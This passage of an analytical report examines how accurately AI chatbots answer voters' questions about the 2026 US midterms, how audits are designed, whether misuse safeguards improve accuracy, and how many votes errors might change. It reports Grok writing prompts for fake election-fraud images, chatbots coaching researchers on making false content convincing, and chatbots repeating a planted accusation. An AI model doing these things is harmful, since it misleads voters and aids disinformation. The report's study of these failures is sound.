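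The error in the original answer is material because it might lead someone who cares about schools to vote against Ruiz. None of the four audits has a rate for exactly this kind of error. The nonprofit's 5.9% is the closest, but it covers only voting logistics.

### Questions, places and length

The nonprofit found that accuracy depended more on which chatbot it asked than on which of its questions it used. Questions differ far more between audits. States United mostly asked about settled procedures that a state website explains. Forum AI asked about disputed news topics, and some of its prompts were slogans, such as "voter ID laws threaten democracy". It counts Iran and the economy among the topics relevant to voting, so claims about the Iranian navy contribute to its error rate of about one in three answers on voting-relevant topics.

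An error rate also depends on which races and questions a study chooses. The nonprofit's 5.1% comes from close races, which attract reporters, so it probably understates the error rate for low-profile candidates. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, chose its ten states partly for their history of controversy over how officials run elections, and Demos asked about candidates' scandals. These choices make sense for finding faults but tend to raise the error rate. The nonprofit also asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races but had no equivalent set for Republicans, so that part of its data cannot show which party's candidates chatbots treat worse.

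The length of a chatbot's answers has a large effect on its error rate, though headlines rarely mention it. Most audits count an answer as wrong if it contains a single error, so an answer with more claims is more likely to be counted as wrong. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and that errors occur independently. About 10% of its answers with five claims would contain an error, compared with about 33% of its answers with twenty claims. A chatbot that writes long answers can therefore have three times the error rate of one that writes short answers, even if their claims are equally reliable. Angwin and colleagues found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones. The rate per answer is still useful because voters who read longer answers do encounter more falsehoods, but auditors who also report the rate per claim can show whether a chatbot's higher error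 rate comes from less reliable claims or longer answers.

### The app, web search and repeated runs

Companies were already disputing tests run through APIs in 2024. Meta's spokesperson called the AI Democracy Projects' results "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, instead of the Meta AI chatbot. Angwin and colleagues replied that many voters may unknowingly use such models through apps that other companies build on them. The API results are relevant to voters who use those apps, but they are weaker evidence about Meta AI.

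When chatbots can search the web, an audit's result also depends on what the web contained that day. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, removed this variation by giving every model the same fixed search results. He asked six models about the 2026 midterms in 3,000 trials and varied only a short note about the user, like those chatbots save as memories. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised by 6.3 percentage points the rate at which the models cited sources that carried misinformation or conspiracy claims. Auditors generally use fresh accounts, so they may miss answers that a regular user would get.

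The results of a single round of testing also go out of date. The largest record of change over time is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 573 questions in 22 wordings each and sent the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Fortune (2025) puts the total at 16 million responses. Some questions had answers that should have stayed the same throughout the campaign, so if a model's answers to these changed, the likely cause was a change in the model rather than in the news.

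Cen and colleagues found both slow drift and sudden shifts in models' answers, and some of the shifts did not match any update a company had announced. Every model's answers also changed somewhat when the prompt included a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They did not calculate an overall error rate, and most of the changes they looked at were mild.

Repeated runs can also make an audit look bigger than it is. The nonprofit's 151,872 answers amount to about 344 per chatbot in each race, many of them replies to the same question on different days. Its 869 answers with fake polls all trace back to one firm. Repetition is a good way to estimate how often voters see a falsehood, but an auditor needs more candidates and questions to find out how many different facts chatbots get wrong.

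### Graders, refusals and averages

Expert graders disagree about whether an answer is accurate. In the 2024 test, 51% of answers were inaccurate according to a majority of the graders, and 63% according to at least one. The graders could also see which model had written each answer, which may have influenced them.

AI judges make it possible to grade thousands of answers, but their mistakes affect the result. Forum AI's judges disagreed with its experts 14% of the time, and they failed 36% of election answers on accuracy. If the same disagreement rate applies to those accuracy verdicts, the experts would have failed between 22% of the answers (if every disagreement was a false alarm) and 50% (if every one was a missed error). The real figure is probably nearer the middle, because some mistakes in each direction cancel out.

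Auditors also have to decide how to count refusals. In the Reuters Institute's test on the 2024 British election, ChatGPT-4o usually answered and was right 78% of the time, while Gemini often declined. The institute's researchers warned that different ways of assessing accuracy give different results. In the nonprofit's 2026 data, 32% of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Suppose a chatbot with those rates gave false answers to 10 of every 100 questions in each language. Its error rate would be 10% in both languages if the auditor divided by all the questions, but about 12% in English and 15% in Spanish if the auditor divided only by the questions answered.

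Finally, an overall rate usually gives each chatbot equal weight, although voters use some more than others. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that 70 to 85% of people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT, with Gemini second. Evertune is a marketing-data company, and its panel may not match the electorate. But if four in five users were on ChatGPT and the rest on Gemini, weighting by use would lower Forum AI's overall error rate from about 30% to about 12%, though the lower figure would not apply to people who use Grok.

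### What a sound audit of answers about candidates needs

To measure how often chatbots misinform voters about candidates, an auditor should draw names at random from official candidate lists, with enough from minor offices to report them separately. Measuring an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points requires about 450 answers, covering many different people. The questions should resemble what voters type. In a briefing on language models and civic discourse, Penn Mediated argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real use to produce meaningful results, and that writing the prompts requires large studies of how people use chatbots. The nonprofit's autocomplete questions are a good substitute for such studies, though people may ask a chatbot longer questions than they type into Google.

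The main test should use the consumer apps with their default settings. An auditor who also uses an API to ask more questions should put a sample of the same questions through both the apps and the API and publish the difference in results. Hagar recommends running each test repeatedly, in random order, and recording which model version replied. Tests of questions about candidates should continue into the last weeks before the vote, when more people are asking and there is less time to correct a mistake.

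At least two people should grade a sample of answers without seeing the chatbot's name, even if AI judges grade the rest. The auditor should publish how often the graders agreed, along with separate counts of false statements, omissions, outdated facts, weak sources and refusals, and of material errors. A composite figure like Forum AI's does little harm if its parts appear beside it.

Angwin et al. and Cen et al. both published their questions and the models' responses, so anyone who disagrees with their definitions can regrade the answers. Few companies or campaigns will accept a damaging figure they cannot check. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies, so that the public and policymakers can understand how AI systems affect politics and have a say in it.

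The hardest part of an audit is establishing the reference answers. For a senator, an auditor can consult roll-call votes and years of reporting. For a school-board candidate, there may be only a filing form and a campaign page, and no document will state that the candidate has never been accused of fraud. The auditor can ask the candidate and search court records, but some claims will remain impossible to confirm or refute. These belong in a separate category, because counting them as correct would make chatbots look most reliable on the candidates about whom they have the least information.

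## Whether safeguards against misuse also prevent errors

AI companies direct much of their election work against deliberate misuse. If that work also made ordinary answers more accurate, there would be little reason to treat errors as a separate problem. A short argument suggests that it doesn't:

1. Safeguards against misuse respond to signs of a harmful purpose, either in the wording of a request or in coordinated behaviour across accounts.
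2. An ordinary question shows no such signs.
3. So the safeguards do nothing when a voter asks an ordinary question, and any error in the answer reaches the voter.

Anthropic's account of its own safeguards fits this description. The company uses automated filters to look for breaches of its usage rules, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic considers it an advantage that enforcement does not interfere with "the millions of ordinary conversations happening every day".

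*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a typical target of safeguards against misuse. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. An operation of that size involves many related requests, while a voter who asks "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?" sends one harmless sentence. A wrong answer could lead the voter to break the law, since some states restrict who may return a ballot.

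The argument could still fail if work against misuse improved answers indirectly. For example, training a model to reject false claims about elections might also teach it the rules for voting. The best evidence on this comes from tests of both abilities in the same models.

### A test of policy compliance

Anthropic's main election test, published in April 2026, uses 600 prompts. Half are harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model passes by declining the harmful requests and complying with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but one of the 600 prompts.

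The pairing is sensible, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But the test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's usage policy, not whether its statements are true. If someone asked for a leaflet about registering to vote and Claude wrote one with the wrong deadline, the response would apparently pass, because Claude did what a legitimate user asked.

Anthropic has published other scores, but a model could do well on those tests and still name the wrong candidates. In simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 95% on a test of political even-handedness, which penalises a model for defending one position at length and giving the other a single sentence.

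### Ordinary and leading questions put to the same models

For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, with advice from current and former election officials, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims about that state's elections. In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on. This produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions.

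In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, about 6% were outdated and about 6% were otherwise inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% could seriously mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and inaccurate answers. That figure is probably too low, because they graded an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or have a similar problem.

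Many of the errors were undramatic. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. That used to be the rule, but a temporary law allows only five calendar days in 2026. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who trusted those models could have missed the deadline by two days.

The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers, and affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining answers were ambiguous.

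How well a model handled leading questions did not reliably predict how well it answered ordinary ones. Grok refuted every leading claim, but only 66% of its English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored highest on ordinary questions, with 89%, followed by Gemini with 84%, although Gemini hedged on 18% of the leading questions. The remaining three models scored between 61% and 64% on ordinary questions.

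The Spanish results also suggest that answering ordinary questions and refuting leading ones depend on different abilities, because switching from English to Spanish hurt the first much more than the second. The share of answers to ordinary questions that were accurate and complete fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse. When the question was whether the voter could vote by mail, only 42% of Spanish answers passed, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. The refutation rate for leading questions fell only from 91% to 89%.

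But part of the contrast comes from the grading, which made leading questions easier to pass. An answer to a leading question passed if it rejected the main claim, even if it got a detail wrong, while an answer to an ordinary question could fail for leaving out one deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues also ran each question only once, and reached every model except Muse Spark through an API, so small differences between models mean little.

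The audit also focuses on elections more than politicians. The ordinary questions were about topics such as registration, identification and mail ballots, and the leading questions were about controversies such as hacked voting machines and voting by noncitizens. None was about a candidate's record or positions. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their encouraging results on false claims may not extend to claims that are new or very local, and most false claims about a school-board candidate would be both.

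### Errors inside correct rebuttals

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, avoided the problem of unequal grading by checking the details of the chatbots' rebuttals. For its August 2026 report, "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?", researchers drew on the social media feeds of people who deny election results, posed as believers, and asked six chatbots about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and similar theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning.

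*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a report that found an inaccuracy or a bad citation in half of the chatbot responses it studied, and a factual error in one in three. An answer could reject a conspiracy theory and still misinform the reader. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Ahmed, who worked on the study, calls this a minor mistake. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the report, told Hendrix that such mistakes might undermine the rebuttals.

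Some of the bad citations were not the chatbots' fault. Norden said many of the broken links led to federal government pages, many of which the Trump administration had taken down. The factual errors are better evidence than the broken links that a chatbot can resist a falsehood and still get its own facts wrong.

To test whether the chatbots would help someone spread the theories, the Brennan Center also asked them for 100 prompts that would make image generators produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused because the request would spread deception. Grok wrote the prompts, and in some runs it pointed out that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

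Grok refuted every leading claim in ISD's audit, so refuting a false claim and refusing to help spread it are evidently separate abilities. This limits what the audit can show about safeguards against misuse, because a leading question from a worried voter isn't misuse, and a model can answer it well without any rule against disinformation.

A more direct comparison is possible for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 99.8% of Anthropic's policy test. In ISD's audit, though, only 64% of its English answers to ordinary questions and about 50% of its Spanish ones were accurate and complete. Grok, which has much looser rules on election disinformation, did slightly better than Claude in English. The prompts and grading differed, and the Brennan Center may have used another version of Grok, so the comparison can't show that safeguards have no effect on accuracy. But if strict rules against misuse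 made ordinary answers much more accurate, Claude should have scored well above Grok.

### Does better factual training serve both ends?

A model with accurate information about how officials count ballots can answer an ordinary question about counting and reject a story about rigged machines. Better factual training, or better sources for web search, might therefore reduce errors and make models harder to mislead.

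ISD's audit suggests that models handle falsehoods better when there is more good information about them. The models did best on claims about past election fraud, which fact-checkers had covered at length, and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on questions with false premises from foreign propaganda, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", asked after Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery.

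This is a reason to expect work on accuracy to help against some falsehoods that people spread deliberately, but not to expect filters and account bans to improve accuracy. Cost also suggests that accuracy needs separate work. Among the five models that ISD reached through an API, the more expensive ones gave more complete answers to ordinary questions. Answers cost about 17.5 cents each from GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents from DeepSeek, whose answers were the least complete. Cost had no such relation to how well the models refuted leading claims, and Grok, the second cheapest, did best at that. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but models may need more computation or searching to get a state's current rules right than to reject a famous conspiracy theory.

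Accurate facts don't prevent misuse either. The chatbots that disputed every conspiracy theory also advised the Brennan Center's researchers on how to make false content about those theories more convincing. A well-informed model may even be more useful to a liar, because it can supply realistic details.

### Planted claims

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

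The next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

Cases like this make it harder to separate error from misuse, because the distinction depends on whether Storm-1516 wanted chatbots to repeat the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations considers that unclear. Either way, a filter on requests would have had nothing to block, since the group did not need to send Gemini or Copilot any requests, and a voter who had heard the rumour could have asked the same question as NewsGuard.

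A warning that sources were scarce might have helped. A new accusation creates what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. A chatbot that pointed this out would protect voters from planted claims and from its own guesses about low-profile candidates, on whom reliable information may never appear.

### Competition for resources

Companies have limited staff and money for election work, so attention to errors might take away from work on preventing misuse. This would be a serious problem, because safeguards on images are still weak. Every generator the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements when the researchers repeated the test on six image generators in October 2026. Ahmed credits OpenAI with switching to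 cartoons for prompts about election fraud. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

Whether to move money from preventing misuse to fixing errors depends on which safeguards would lose it. Chatbots already reject well-known conspiracy theories in text almost every time, so more work on that would probably achieve little. Taking money from image safeguards would be a real loss. But much of the work on errors requires different skills, such as tracking changes in state election law, and some of it falls to election officials. Norden complains that companies now do too little about elections altogether. He told Hendrix that the website for the promises they made before the 2024 election seems to have disappeared.

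Preventing errors also deserves resources because ordinary use is common. A Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, and that 42% of those users search for information with them.

### Shared and separate remedies

Some remedies help with both problems, but most of the usual ones help with only one.

| Remedy | Effect on deliberate misuse | Effect on unprompted errors |
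|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and bans on accounts | Reduce it | None |
| Refusal to make realistic fake images | Reduces it | None |
| Markers that identify AI-made images | Make fakes easier to expose | Help when a voter asks whether an image is real |
| Warnings that sources are few or weak | Limit the reach of planted claims | Reduce false confidence |
| Tests on new and local false claims | Show where planted claims would succeed | Show where models accept false premises |
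| Up-to-date official web pages | Little | Reduce errors about voting rules |
| Checks of ordinary answers against reference answers | None | Show companies what to correct |
| Links in place of AI answers on elections | Keep planted claims out of answers | Prevent errors, but also withhold correct answers |

Replacing answers with links, as Google did for a time in February 2026, is an exception to the claim that safeguards respond only to a harmful purpose, because it applies to a whole topic no matter who asks or why.

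Markers that identify AI-generated images are promising but unreliable so far. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's study failed to recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves, so a chatbot might tell a voter that a fake photograph of a ballot drop box is real. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires companies to mark the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools, but one company's tool may not be able to read another's markers. Norden said that Gemini had begun to use the markers and had improved, but Ahmed reports that chatbots still failed a follow-up test.

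Who should correct an error depends on its cause. In Arizona, no model in ISD's audit gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, which suggests that current rules were hard to find online. Election officials there could help by removing old pages and making new ones readable to search crawlers. In Ohio, the best model did so 83% of the time and the worst 30%. The information must have been available, so the weaker models' makers have more to fix.

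Correcting one answer may not correct the same mistake elsewhere. Utah asks voters for four digits of an identification number on mail ballots, but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked directly about the rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of their 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. A company that tested only the direct question would conclude that its model explains the rule correctly.

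These remedies are harder to apply to candidates, whose records and beliefs no election office sets out.

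## How false answers could affect an election

A false statement about a candidate can get past every safeguard and still leave the result of an election unchanged. It changes the result only if all of the following happen:

1. Voters ask a chatbot about the race.
2. Some of them receive a material error.
3. Some of those voters believe it.
4. Some of the believers vote differently or stay at home.
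5. The changed votes don't cancel out, and the race is close enough for the remainder to matter.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many voters ask chatbots about politicians, and audits give a rough idea of how often the answers are wrong. The evidence on whether voters believe the answers is mostly indirect, and there is very little evidence on what they do afterwards.

### How many voters ask

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Other polls found much higher figures. In late September, 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Demos put the share of British adults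 who used chatbots for election information at 20% in May.

The two American polls differ by far more than their margins of error, and the questions probably explain most of the gap. Pew asked about current use, while AP-NORC, the polling centre behind Labow's figure, also counted people who only planned to use AI, some of whom will never have done so. AP-NORC also asked about "AI", which may have made people think of the summaries above search results, whereas Pew asked about chatbots. However, Pew finished its survey 16 days before the election, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot after that.

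Demos' figure comes from an online survey of 2,005 UK adults in the week before the May elections, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. People who answer online surveys may use chatbots more than others do. In Scotland, researchers got lower figures when they asked about particular uses. About 10% of respondents had used AI to research parties, candidates or leaders or to check political claims, and 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, according to the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*.

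Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who sometimes did.

Pew's 8% is the best figure for estimating effects on the midterms, because it covers current use of chatbots for that election. But it is a share of adults, although Wilkins and others have reported it as a share of voters. The share among voters could be lower, because older people vote more and use chatbots less, or higher, because voters are more interested in politics.

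Most of the 8% of U.S. adults who used chatbots for election information wanted to know about candidates. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the 427 respondents in this group, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 65% looked for information about candidates' lives and careers. Only 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose, or about 3% of all adults.

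The voters who would be easiest to sway may also be less likely to ask a chatbot. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Among those undecided between the parties in the congressional election, 9% said so. But undecided voters were less likely to use any of the sources in the poll, so those who do ask a chatbot might have less other information to compare with its answer.

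AI summaries above search results could reach many more people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that six in ten US adults read them, and 62% of the voters in the caucusai poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Neither figure measures how many people read a summary about a candidate, since Google doesn't provide one for every search.

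### Whether voters believe the answers

Most Americans say they don't trust AI very much. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 9% of adults were very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not confident. Chatbots ranked last among 15 sources of information about the government, and 71% of adults trusted them only a little or not at all. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

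These polls probably understate trust among people who ask chatbots about candidates. About half of US adults don't use chatbots at all, and someone who asks one about a candidate presumably expects a useful answer. Confidence is also rising from a low level. The share who were not confident in AI's information fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. This suggests some caution among users, but people can only report the errors they recognised, so their answers would leave out any false claims about a candidate that they believed.

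Checking is a weak defence against false answers if people use a chatbot to do it. In Pew's survey, 71% of people who used chatbots for election information had checked claims with one. Only 4% of adults told AP-NORC that they would turn to a chatbot first to verify news about the midterms, but the 37% who would search the internet first may also see an AI summary.

General distrust of AI may also do little to stop people from believing a particular false answer. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a chatbot that argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. Both groups' confidence in their beliefs fell by similar amounts. The chatbot used facts to correct falsehoods, so the result may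 not hold for a chatbot that spreads falsehoods by mistake.

Suspicion of political bias seems to matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A Republican who considers chatbots left-wing might therefore doubt what one says about a scandal involving a Republican candidate, whether it is true or false.

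### What the persuasion experiments measured

Two experiments published in 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, found that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions. Both are useful evidence about belief and voting, but the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. They compare this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison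 is inexact, because a person can move three points on the scale without changing their vote.

According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump said they would after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot persuaded one in 21 of those who had not intended to vote for Harris. In similar tests in Canada and Poland, the figure was roughly one in ten. David Rand, who worked on both experiments, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

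The chatbots mostly persuaded people with facts and evidence, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to facts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the larger experiment, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, but this often made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

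The false claims probably did not make these conversations more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered most. After adjusting for that number, they found that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an expert who makes the same point about both papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a false claim can mislead a voter even if it is no more persuasive than a true one.

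A chatbot that makes a mistake should usually be less persuasive than the chatbots in these experiments, which argued for a single conclusion and could answer objections. Conversations in the UK experiment lasted nine minutes on average. An ordinary answer may contain one false statement about a candidate among a dozen true ones, some of them favourable to that candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion on a 100-point scale. If a single mistake about a candidate's position had an effect of that size, it would change very few votes.

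Other differences could make an error more influential. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), while a voter who asks a neutral question has less reason to be on guard. A false accusation of a crime may also matter far more than an average claim about policy. The UK experiment provides little evidence on this because its designers removed survey topics that named individual people.

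Neither experiment directly tested the effect of a false answer. Such a test would give half of a group of voters an accurate answer about a candidate, give the other half the same answer with one false statement added, and compare how the two halves intended to vote.

### From belief to the ballot

Some voters act on what chatbots tell them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article describes Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, who asked Claude for strategic advice on stopping a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, checked some of Claude's links and then filled out a primary ballot from its summary. This took about an hour, compared with 20 hours of research before the previous election. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian,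 and was "not sure that everything was correct" in its answer.

These accounts show that a chatbot's answer can be the last thing a voter reads before choosing, but not how these voters would have chosen without it, or that any of them relied on a false statement.

Errors probably change fewer votes in a two-party general election, where most voters would need a strong reason to abandon their party. A Democrat who reads that the Democratic candidate once opposed a school funding bill may be disappointed but still vote for the party. In a primary or a nonpartisan school board race, voters need much less reason to switch candidates, and party labels don't help them choose. Those races also tend to have more low-profile candidates, and chatbots are more likely to be wrong about them.

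### A worked estimate

Suppose 500,000 people vote in a race. If 8% of them ask a chatbot about the election, that makes 40,000 people, and if half of those ask about this race, 20,000. If 10% of these receive a material error, 2,000 voters are misinformed. If 5% of the misinformed change their vote as a result, the errors change 100 votes:

500,000 × 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 100

That is 0.02% of the votes. The 8% is Pew's figure for adults, and the half who ask about this race is a guess. The 10% error rate is close to the 10.9% of answers in Gardner's audit that contained a clear error or a misleading claim, though many of those faults would not be material. The final 5%, the share who believe the error and act on it, is the least certain. It is about the same as the one in 21 people whom the pro-Harris chatbot won over, so it is probably too high for a single mistake in a neutral answer.

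Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask a chatbot about the election | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| Of those, share who ask about this race | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Of those, share who receive a material error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, share who change their vote | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Votes changed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The high estimate is a hundred times the low one. A factor of ten comes from uncertainty about the share of people who change their vote, so better evidence on that share would narrow the range more than another survey of chatbot use would.

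Chatbot use may also grow quickly. The share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004, according to caucusai. If 29% of voters asked chatbots and nothing else changed, the middle estimate would rise from 100 votes to about 360. Cutting the chatbots' error rate from 10% to under 3% would bring it back to about 100.

None of these estimates includes search summaries. If 30% of the 500,000 voters read a summary about the race, 5% of those summaries contained a material error, and 2% of the people who read an erroneous summary changed their vote, another 150 votes would change. All three percentages are guesses, but they show how summaries could change more votes than chatbots even if each summary was less likely to contain an error or sway its reader.

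### Scattered and repeated errors

The effect of 100 changed votes depends on which way they go. Suppose Ana Ruiz is running against Tom Cole, and the chatbots' mistakes are scattered, so that each changed vote is equally likely to switch between them in either direction. Most of the changes then cancel out, and the margin moves by only about 16 votes on average.

Now suppose all 100 voters read the same false story about Ruiz and switched to Cole. Ruiz would lose 100 votes and Cole would gain 100, so the margin would move by 200. If the 100 stayed home instead, it would move by 100.

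Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because many voters use the same few chatbots, which often rely on the same pages. Suppose the 100 changed votes come from four different errors, each of which moves 25 votes from one candidate to the other, in a random direction. The margin then has a 50% chance of moving by 100 votes, a 12.5% chance of moving by 200, and a 37.5% chance of not moving. The average change is 75 votes, nearly five times the average when every voter's error is independent. To judge the risk to a result, an auditor therefore needs to know both how many answers are wrong and how many different errors caused them.

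A repeated error can also reach more people than a typical error rate suggests. If half of the 20,000 people who ask about the race use one chatbot, and it tells all of them that Ruiz has withdrawn, it misinforms 10,000 voters instead of 2,000. If 5% of those voters switch to Cole, the margin moves by 1,000 votes. Grok's false claim about ballot deadlines in 2024 was one such error. But a widely repeated error is also easier for a campaign or election official to notice and correct.

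Omissions are unlikely to cancel out, because they tend to hurt the same candidates. CyberScoop describes answers that name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, and chatbots don't regularly make the opposite error of mentioning only the minor parties. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates were less accurate, but this is weaker evidence of a skew in ordinary answers. Those chatbots were trying to help the candidates, so their false claims presumably favoured them.

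Even a shift of 200 votes would rarely decide a race with 500,000 voters, because the margin would have to be within 0.04% of the votes cast. Some races are that close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Errors are also more likely to decide at least one of the hundreds of races in a midterm election than to decide any particular race.

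In a local race with 5,000 voters, the middle estimate is one changed vote. This could understate the risk, because chatbots know less about local candidates and voters have fewer other sources to check an answer against.

### Harm without a changed result

In the middle estimate, 2,000 people receive a material error and 1,900 of them vote as they would have anyway. Some of those 1,900 may still believe the error. If it was an invented bribery scandal, Ruiz could win and still have hundreds of constituents who think she is corrupt. They might be less willing to ask her office for help or to support her next campaign. A losing candidate may suffer more, since the story could still damage their reputation when they return to an ordinary job.

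A wrong answer about voting rules can make someone miss a deadline and lose their vote, which matters even if it doesn't change who wins. About 3% of US adults used chatbots for information about registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to Pew's figures.

Other voters may give up on finding out where candidates stand. If one chatbot says Ruiz supported the school funding bill and another says she opposed it, a voter with little time may skip that race. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of adults who found it easy to get factual information about candidates and their positions fell from 45% in 2024 to 37% in 2026. Chatbots may have contributed to this drop, but so may campaigns, social media and the decline of local news, and the polls can't separate their effects.

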